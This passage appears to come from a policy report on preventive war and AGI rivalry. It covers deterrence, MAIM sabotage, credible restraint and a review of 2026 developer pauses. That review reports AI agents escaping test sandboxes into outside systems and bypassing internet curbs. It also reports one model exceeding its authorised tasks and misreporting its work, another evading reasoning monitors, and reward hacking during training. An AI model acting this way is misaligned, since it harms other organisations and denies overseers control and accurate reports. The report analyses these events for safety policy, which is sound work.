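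The pressure to attack depends on how much power leaders expect AGI to bring, how soon they expect it, and how long they think the first state to get it would stay ahead. In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists four things that advocates of AGI have claimed it could give a state: military and cyber power that others cannot defend against, protection from even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating rival political systems. A leader who expects all four has much more to fear from a rival's programme than one who expects a moderate rise in productivity.

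The earlier worked example assumed a permanent shift in power. Suppose instead that a rival's lead raises its power by 0.6 for a limited time, that each state's share of the pie follows its power, and that the declining state would lose 4 years of pie in a war. At a discount rate of 0.05, the declining state would lose about 12 years of pie to a permanent lead, 4.7 to a ten-year lead and 1.7 to a three-year lead. On these illustrative figures, it would have reason to fight to prevent the permanent lead, only a slight reason to prevent the ten-year one, and none to prevent the three-year one. A short lead would be more dangerous if the leader could use it to make its advantage permanent.

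Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the danger of an all-out race comes from the expectation that the first mover will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend that the United States make its AI infrastructure more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

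Leaders who have a motive for war must also decide that force would serve them better than their other options. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, believing that China could make better use of the technology. China would then want to steal American research, so an attack that disrupted the research would be counterproductive.

The bargaining model suggests one reason why a state with a monopoly on AGI might be more willing to fight. Before AGI exists, a state that fears a rival's breakthrough has to act on a forecast, whereas a state that already has AGI knows what it would lose if its rival got it too. Suppose a state would lose 4 years of pie by launching a preventive attack and 10 if its rival succeeded. Attacking is then worthwhile if the rival's chance of success is above 40 percent. A state that puts the chance of a foreign breakthrough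 at 30 percent waits, while a state that has AGI and is 90 percent sure that its rival will soon get it attacks. If AGI has also given the state weapons that halve its losses from attacking, the threshold falls to 20 percent. But the state would have less reason to fight if it expected to keep pulling ahead, or if it could hold its rival back by restricting exports of advanced chips.

### How nuclear weapons limit the shift

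Fearon, whose 1995 model underlies much of this theory, argues in his essay for Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Before nuclear weapons, a state generally could not destroy an opponent's cities without first defeating its army, so security depended on the relative size of armies and economies. A state whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack can destroy an invader's cities even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. A state that became enormously rich through AGI would still face nuclear retaliation if it invaded such a rival.

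To overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, a state would need either a first strike that reliably destroyed the rival's arsenal or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stocks of weapons at about the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. The rival could add decoys, vary its forces' movements at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If the state built a perfect missile shield, the rival could try to smuggle small nuclear bombs into the state's territory.

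In the bargaining model, nuclear weapons can make war so destructive that no power shift would justify it. If a nuclear war would do each of two patient states harm equal to 60 percent of the value of everything in dispute, the probability of winning would have to shift by more than 1.2 to justify fighting, but a probability cannot change by more than 1. A government that thought AGI threatened its survival might still prefer nuclear war to waiting, so Fearon's argument also depends on persuading governments that their survival is not at risk.

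Fearon accepts that AGI could matter in smaller conflicts. A state might use it to seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent cared less about, or to improve its targeting early in a war over Taiwan. AGI might also make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, and the threatened state could respond with more weapons or a riskier posture. These measures take time, so the speed of AI progress still matters. He thinks it plausible that shorter timelines would increase the risk of panicked responses.

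His argument does not extend to humans facing an AI system. He writes that he has no considered view on AI systems that act as independent agents, and the threat of nuclear retaliation would deter such a system only if it had something to lose in the places under threat. The argument also does not cover states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. He concedes that nothing much could be done against an AI that could make huge majorities of people believe whatever its owner wanted, though he considers that fanciful.

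### What leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, governments may act on a different view of it. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs and expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than the actual rate of progress or what happens once a state reaches AGI. A leader who wrongly expects a rival to escape nuclear retaliation has the same motive to attack as one who is right.

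Such mistakes are easy to make because AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft. Rendall and colleagues point out that two governments could both expect to win the same war. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its computer systems. They add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

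The available evidence on Chinese views is fairly reassuring for now. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it into a race. Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not foresee a moment when China will be at a profound strategic disadvantage, and expect a gradual competition in which the spread and use of AI matter as much as having the best model. But those views could change quickly if one country made a visible breakthrough.

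RAND has studied how people might advise a government in that situation through its "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants discuss an acute crisis with a simulated national security adviser. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a scenario called "Two Moonshots", which RAND ran six times. Participants who saw a first-mover advantage urged a more aggressive response, and their advice also depended on how much time they thought they had.

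This fits the theory, since a state loses more by waiting if a rival's lead will last, and has less time to try alternatives if the window is short. But six runs are too few to estimate how often a real government would choose force, and the participants did not face the consequences of their choices. In RAND's newsletter on AGI, Girven describes the exercises as a source of structured feedback for a policy field that is "still largely speculative". The series includes other scenarios, such as "Cyber Surprise", and comparing their results could help show whether the pattern depends on the details of one imagined crisis.

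### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that would never start a nuclear war over AI might still sabotage a rival's data centre. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that great powers will sabotage the data centres of any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest place *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end of estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict, and Burdette's work at the low end.

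The MAIM argument, as Mazarr quotes it, is that a rival's race to superintelligence endangers other states' survival whether the rival loses control of the system or keeps control and gains an AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's. Other states therefore have reason to act before they know which outcome to expect. Their options range from covert interference with training to attacks on data centres. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the predicted attacks could include physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that training requires.

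If every state expects its rivals to stop a bid for superintelligence, none should make one. Debs and Monteiro's model produces the same result when the declining state always detects its rival's growth and would rather attack than accept it. MAIM therefore requires that states can see a bid for superintelligence in time and can stop it without unacceptable consequences for themselves.

Mazarr doubts both conditions. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also thinks intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. If a state waits for certainty, its rival may reach superintelligence and become able to block the attack.

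Acting on weaker evidence creates a different danger, that a state will respond to a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival carries out 20 large training runs in a year, none of them a bid for superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies have a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging each one. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that two states watching each other in this way could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

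Sabotage could still be tempting because it requires far fewer resources than war. Mueller notes that even a small chance of success may justify an attack that requires few resources. Some cyberattacks are also hard to trace, which makes it harder to threaten retaliation. But sabotage may only delay a programme, and it may lead to the war the attacker was trying to avoid.

By a rough calculation, such a delay would justify only a small risk of escalation. Suppose an attacker gains half a year of pie by delaying a rival for a year, and uses up a tenth of a year of pie on the sabotage. If the attacker would lose 10 years of pie in a war, sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance of escalation is below 4 percent. If the rival can recover in three months and the benefit shrinks in proportion, the chance must be below 0.25 percent. States would therefore have more reason to attack parts of a programme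 that are slow to replace, but such damage might also provoke a stronger response.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, who have replied to critics of MAIM, argue that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". If they are right, a state would have a motive to act even if it could not identify the right moment. But their claim does not answer the objection about the threshold, because distrust does not help a state tell an ordinary training run from a bid for dominance.

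Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, comes closer to proposing a solution. States would agree on safety and security standards, check compliance partly by tracking advanced chips, and respond to violations with measures that could range from trade restrictions to the threat of military action. He distinguishes such a response from an ordinary preventive strike because the other side would have violated a well-defined rule. Compliance with a rule about the use of computing power would also be easier to observe than a rival's distance from superintelligence.

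The growth of a rival country's AI capabilities is difficult to observe. One country may secretly control a data centre in another, the same chips can serve many purposes, and better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware. Brundage suggests accounting for how each country uses most of its computing power, so that the unexplained remainder, which he calls "dark compute", stays small. Inspections detailed enough to do this could expose information that countries want to keep secret, a problem that has blocked other arms-control agreements.

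Mazarr expects that states will not need a threshold for attack. He thinks superintelligence will emerge from many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment will offer a chance of complete dominance. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each improves its intelligence gathering, keeps investing in AI and makes its infrastructure harder to disable. He thinks MAIM is based on a misreading of the Cold War, which in his view stayed stable because neither side could gain from striking first.

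His proposal depends heavily on the forecast of gradual progress. He accepts that a single, profound threshold could change his conclusion. A long, steady shift can also justify prevention if the declining state can foresee where it will end. Resilience helps in either case because it makes an attack less likely to work, but well-protected data centres could also let a leading state extend its lead before anyone could stop it.

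### Is a faster race safer?

Writers who agree that states might misjudge AI progress disagree about whether speeding it up would help. In her volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. Each may assume the worst and strike before it falls further behind. She cites the repeated US-Soviet crises from 1945 to 1962, including those over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter period before AGI would reduce this danger if governments could follow each other's progress.

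Kreps also thinks AGI could help prevent crises by predicting how an opponent would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Governments could run separate systems but compare their forecasts through shared protocols. They would still have to agree on what to put into the models, and she acknowledges that states relying on the same flawed assumptions could all make the same mistake.

Brundage considers speed itself the problem. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners, and that governments will face the same temptation as they adopt AI for national security. In earlier years, companies sometimes held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. The three leading companies' safety policies allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. This is good evidence that competition weakens testing,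 but weaker evidence that fast progress makes states more likely to attack each other.

Brundage argues by comparison with the Cold War, when the superpowers had years to develop doctrines, diplomatic contacts and confidence-building measures. AI, by contrast, could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. He warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a clash before humans can intervene. He also warns of "preemptive war" to stop a rival from gaining an intolerable advantage, which this report would call preventive war.

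Kreps's conclusion holds only if fast progress remains visible. She assumes that governments can observe benchmark results, the scale of training and other signs of capability, and she suggests tracking computing power and energy use. But she recognises that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not. The stronger unreleased models at American companies in 2026 show that important progress can occur out of rivals' sight, even when companies publish many results. Brundage's conclusion holds only if institutions adapt more slowly than AI improves. Rapid progress would be less dangerous if governments had working verification and crisis procedures before a jump in capability.

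Their timelines also differ widely. Writing in September 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. A race that is fast by Kreps's timeline could still leave more time for diplomacy than the one Brundage feared.

The bargaining model gives another reason for caution about a fast race, even an open one. Faster progress can increase the leader's power without lengthening its lead in months. Suppose, for illustration, that one state is always six months ahead of another and that the rule from Ord's chess example applies, so the odds of prevailing equal the ratio of their AI capabilities.

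| Time for capabilities to double | Leader's capability relative to its rival's | Leader's chance of prevailing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 59% |
| 6 months | 2 times | 67% |
| 3 months | 4 times | 80% |
| 1 month | 64 times | 98% |

If the doubling time of AI capability falls from 12 months to 3, the leader's chance of prevailing rises by 21 percentage points, even if its rival can see every step and stays exactly six months behind. The rival therefore still loses relative power. Nuclear deterrence would probably keep the actual change in power much smaller, and countries may need years to turn new capabilities into working weapons.

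The United States did not attack the Soviet bomb programme in the late 1940s, which suggests that slow progress that rivals cannot see clearly is not always more dangerous. Kreps's argument is stronger when states already fear the worst and new information would show that their fears are exaggerated.

### Can a leading state promise restraint?

A state about to gain such an advantage could try to reassure its rivals instead of giving it up. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could credibly promise not to use AI to threaten other nations' survival, which they call "trampling". They are especially concerned with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a state's ability to get its way in every area of power and keep that ability indefinitely. They do not assume that AI will make such an advantage possible, but a rival's fear of it might be enough to cause a war.

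The United States could try to show that it does not want to trample other states, or it could make trampling them damaging to itself or impossible. For example, a president could publicly promise to respect other states' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. Political scientists call this "tying hands". Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make trampling very difficult even for a government that later wanted to do it.

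Promises that depend on penalties weaken as the leading state grows stronger. If the United States would lose 5 percent of its present annual output by breaking a promise, the same absolute loss would be only 0.5 percent once AI had made its economy ten times larger. The gains from dominating other states might also have grown by then. An aggressive government could therefore behave well until it no longer needed anyone's trust. Other countries could impose penalties only if they still had some leverage, and American voters might not punish a leader who broke a promise to a foreign adversary.

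A sincere promise can also fail because governments change. A rival that trusts the current president may not trust the next one, or may expect anyone with overwhelming power to become more aggressive. Patell and Guest show formally that a signal that would be credible if a state's intentions were fixed can lose its credibility when those intentions may change.

The government would have to make the promise, even though companies are developing the technology. Governments can buy or take control of what companies build, and rivals may see close ties between a company and its government where few exist. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power.

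Patell and Guest consider several measures, including writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications for AI models' behaviour, using hardware to prevent models from having certain capabilities, and changing how the US government authorises the use of powerful AI. They also discuss more speculative technical mechanisms that depend on future inventions. They conclude that if a rival is certain that only the United States will gain powerful new capabilities, credible restraint is difficult and would probably require both substantial policy changes and technical breakthroughs.

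A rival is easier to reassure if it doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use one to trample others. Suppose the rival would attack only if it put the chance that all three are true above 10 percent. If it sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it if so, reassurance only has to bring the perceived chance of trampling down to 40 percent. If the rival puts both of those chances at 80 percent, the figure falls to about 16 percent, and if it is certain of both, to 10 percent.

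Better visibility could therefore reduce or increase a rival's incentive for preventive action, depending on what the rival learned. A modest promise would be enough to reassure a rival that saw evidence of slower AI progress than it had feared, but one that saw evidence of an approaching breakthrough would need a much stronger promise. The promise might not have to be permanent, since a rival that expected to catch up in five years would need reassurance only until then. But an American presidential term lasts four years, so even a five-year promise could outlast the government that made it.

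## What has triggered restrictions on AI systems in practice

Wars over AI remain hypothetical, but developers have already restricted AI systems. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their training and testing, and OpenAI dropped one model weeks before its planned release. These episodes belong to the main case, humans facing AI systems, and let us test the prediction that humans will restrict a system because of how strong they expect it to become, and not only because of harm it has already done.

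These episodes cannot be used to test the rest of the theory, because the developers were restricting their own products, which they could stop at any time and to which they offered nothing in return. The episodes are evidence about when and why developers restrict a system, but not about whether humans and an AI system could reach a deal.

If developers restrict AI systems because of how capable they expect them to be, we would expect them to act before any serious harm and to restrict unfinished models too. If they are instead responding to past harm, we would expect them to act after an incident and resume once they have repaired the fault. Several of the main episodes below involve reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

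| Restriction | Main trigger | What stopped | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after its July incident | Incident | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, but the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Training resumed under stricter controls |
| Anthropic, after its July disclosures | Incident | Higher-risk RL training and some cyber tests | Several weeks for the RL training | Most RL training had resumed by 31 August |
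| OpenAI, 7 August | Suspected capability | Work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Until each project met them | OpenAI released Astra in September |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Incident | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Measured behaviour | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent for that version | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

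### Halts after incidents

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and, according to Fortune (2026), four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

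Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a configuration mistake left internet access open in another organisation's test environment. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also stopped using higher-risk RL environments, the sets of tasks and tools on which its models train. By 31 August most RL training had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting manual review or better monitoring.

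OpenAI's September halt was broader. An agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company as explaining that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI also decided never to resume training that model, even though the training already penalised what the agent had done.

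OpenAI resumed training frontier models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this on 23 October. It kept one restriction, and in November it was still training frontier models without live internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its training environments. They found flaws in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. METR and Redwood Research separately disclosed weaknesses they had found earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but neither organization had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training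 after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI stopped work on all its strongest models after the September incident, even though it had done little harm. The incident mattered because a safeguard had failed, and other models may have relied on the same safeguard. A small incident can therefore prompt a broad restriction by changing how operators expect other systems to behave, even if those systems have caused no harm.

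The hold on OpenAI's largest RL run is closer to what the theory predicts. The run was for future versions of Astra, and Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). The company delayed the growth of its models so that it could prepare, and did not try to prevent that growth.

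Both of OpenAI's incidents also suggest that developers can act late. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In August it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. In September an automatic stop failed, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. That delay did little damage when the agent was questioning a chatbot, but a more capable system could do much more damage in that time.

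### Tests of capability and behaviour

On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra, a model that it did not connect with any incident. After a few days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities. A model can meet this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

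Of all the pauses, this one best supports the prediction, because OpenAI acted on what the model might be able to do. But OpenAI did not extend the pause when it confirmed its suspicion. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and also that the model's safeguards were now good enough for release, with its most advanced cyber abilities initially limited to a small group of testers. In one set of tests, which tempted models to attack nearby systems instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but less so if Astra could recognise the tests.

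OpenAI was responding to the gap between Astra's abilities and its own safeguards. This fits the bargaining model, in which better containment can offset a system's growth. But containment takes resources. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the model activity it covered, and said that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

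The US government has also required developers to restrict models because of their capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials judged its capabilities similar to those of the models that prompted the earlier restrictions.

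OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests found that the model went beyond its authorised tasks and did not always accurately disclose what it had done, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model for further training, so shelving the release did not stop the growth in capability. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed less than two months later. OpenAI's own tests found that the new version was in some cases better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, according to passages quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

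Anthropic had taken smaller steps in response to its models' behaviour earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without completing its tasks. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month after problems began to appear faster than its staff could fix them. It flagged more than a tenth of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs.

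### What forecasts changed

Forecasts have mostly reinforced other reasons for restricting AI systems. When OpenAI explained its August slowdown, it cited "rapid progress in our internal research" alongside the Hugging Face incident and Astra's suspected abilities. All three reasons arose within a few weeks, so it is hard to tell whether the forecast alone would have led to the slowdown.

Anthropic's security effort in April relied more heavily on a forecast. The company saw where the use of autonomous agents was heading and concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new product features and took some researchers off training. Most teams had met their goals by early summer. The forecast allowed Anthropic to start early, but it did not show where the company's controls would fail,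 and the effort overlooked tests in other organisations' environments, where the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July took place.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to help prepare for a danger that its signatories expect to grow. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed the letter when it appeared on 28 July. They warned that society might need a way to buy time as AI increasingly automated its own development, and asked the government to support an international effort to build the necessary tools. Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for mechanisms to use later, not an immediate slowdown.

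Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for embedded evaluators, coordination between developers, and international cooperation. The evaluators have been its clearest practical result, but they have no reported power to limit growth. The letter and the essay changed what developers publicly supported, but OpenAI and Anthropic cited incidents and test results as the reasons for their own halts.

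OpenAI's new rules for training may matter more. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule can delay a run even if nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI described full safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation, as an aspiration. By November, it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements were slowing the release of models.

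The ability to speed up AI development has so far led to safeguards instead of a halt, although the theory would predict the strongest response to systems with this ability because it most directly affects future power. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and the company responded with closer monitoring and alignment checks. Anthropic's current policy requires the company to pursue the relevant goals in a public safety plan when a model reaches the threshold for automated research.

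### Why pausing alone is expensive

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles catastrophic risks, once committed Anthropic to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic weakened that pledge in February 2026, partly because of what might happen if one developer paused alone. The new version includes risk reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals that GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as ambitious but not binding. The earlier pledge was less firm than it appeared, because the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise it if competitors did not make similar commitments.

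Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes developers who increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary but would be at a disadvantage if they slowed down alone. Suppose, for illustration, that two equally advanced companies each have a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each company would lose 10 units in a disaster, whichever of them caused it. A company that pauses removes its own risk but gives up 2 units. If only one company pauses, it also loses customers worth 2 units to its rival. The table shows the first company's average loss.

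| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| **Company continues** | 1.0 | 5.1 |

Each company does better by continuing, whether or not the other pauses. Both therefore continue and lose an average of 5.1 units each, although each would lose only 2 if both paused.

The result depends on the value of the customers who would leave. If they were worth less than 0.1 units, each company would pause even if its rival did not. Between 0.1 and 1 unit, each would pause if it were sure the other would too, so the companies would need only a reliable way to check on each other. Above 1 unit, they would also need a penalty for breaking the agreement. The tools requested in the letter could help in the middle range, but above it they could help only if a government was also willing to enforce a pause.

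Customers have little time or reason to leave during an 11-day halt to internal training, which may be why developers have been willing to pause alone for short periods. Both companies also stopped only the parts of their work they could not trust, according to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the August pauses. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards and does not require a fixed delay. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) questions whether market pressure will always leave developers enough time.

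Anthropic's August pause came six months after it weakened its pledge, so a company can pause without a binding promise. The old pledge would have mattered most if Anthropic had needed a long pause while competitors continued, and none of the 2026 episodes required that.

### Security, liability and reputation

Ordinary security work explains much of this record without any theory of power shifts. A company has to fix software that breaks into other organisations' systems, whether or not it expects the software to become more capable. Most of the pauses fit this explanation, because training resumed once engineers had improved the controls. The hold on future versions of Astra and Anthropic's security effort in April fit it less well, because in both cases expected capability growth partly determined how much security the company wanted.

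Fear of legal action probably mattered too. After July, OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and was seeking an order to stop it deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. A Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was also due the week OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Liability is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's measures in February and April, which came before the lawsuit and the July disclosures. But Anthropic's account of those measures dates from 31 August, when it had good reason to show that it had acted early.

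Concern for its reputation could have pushed OpenAI either to release GPT-6.1 Astra or to hold it back. Holding it back meant giving up a new product on the eve of its developer conference, on the same day its main rival launched one. But releasing a model that misreported its own work could have damaged OpenAI's reputation with business customers, so commercial caution and concern about safety both favoured withholding it.

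Most of the evidence for these motives comes from the developers' own posts, and it covers only the restrictions they disclosed. A developer that expects a dangerous jump in capability and carries on anyway has no restriction to announce, so the known cases cannot show how often this happens.
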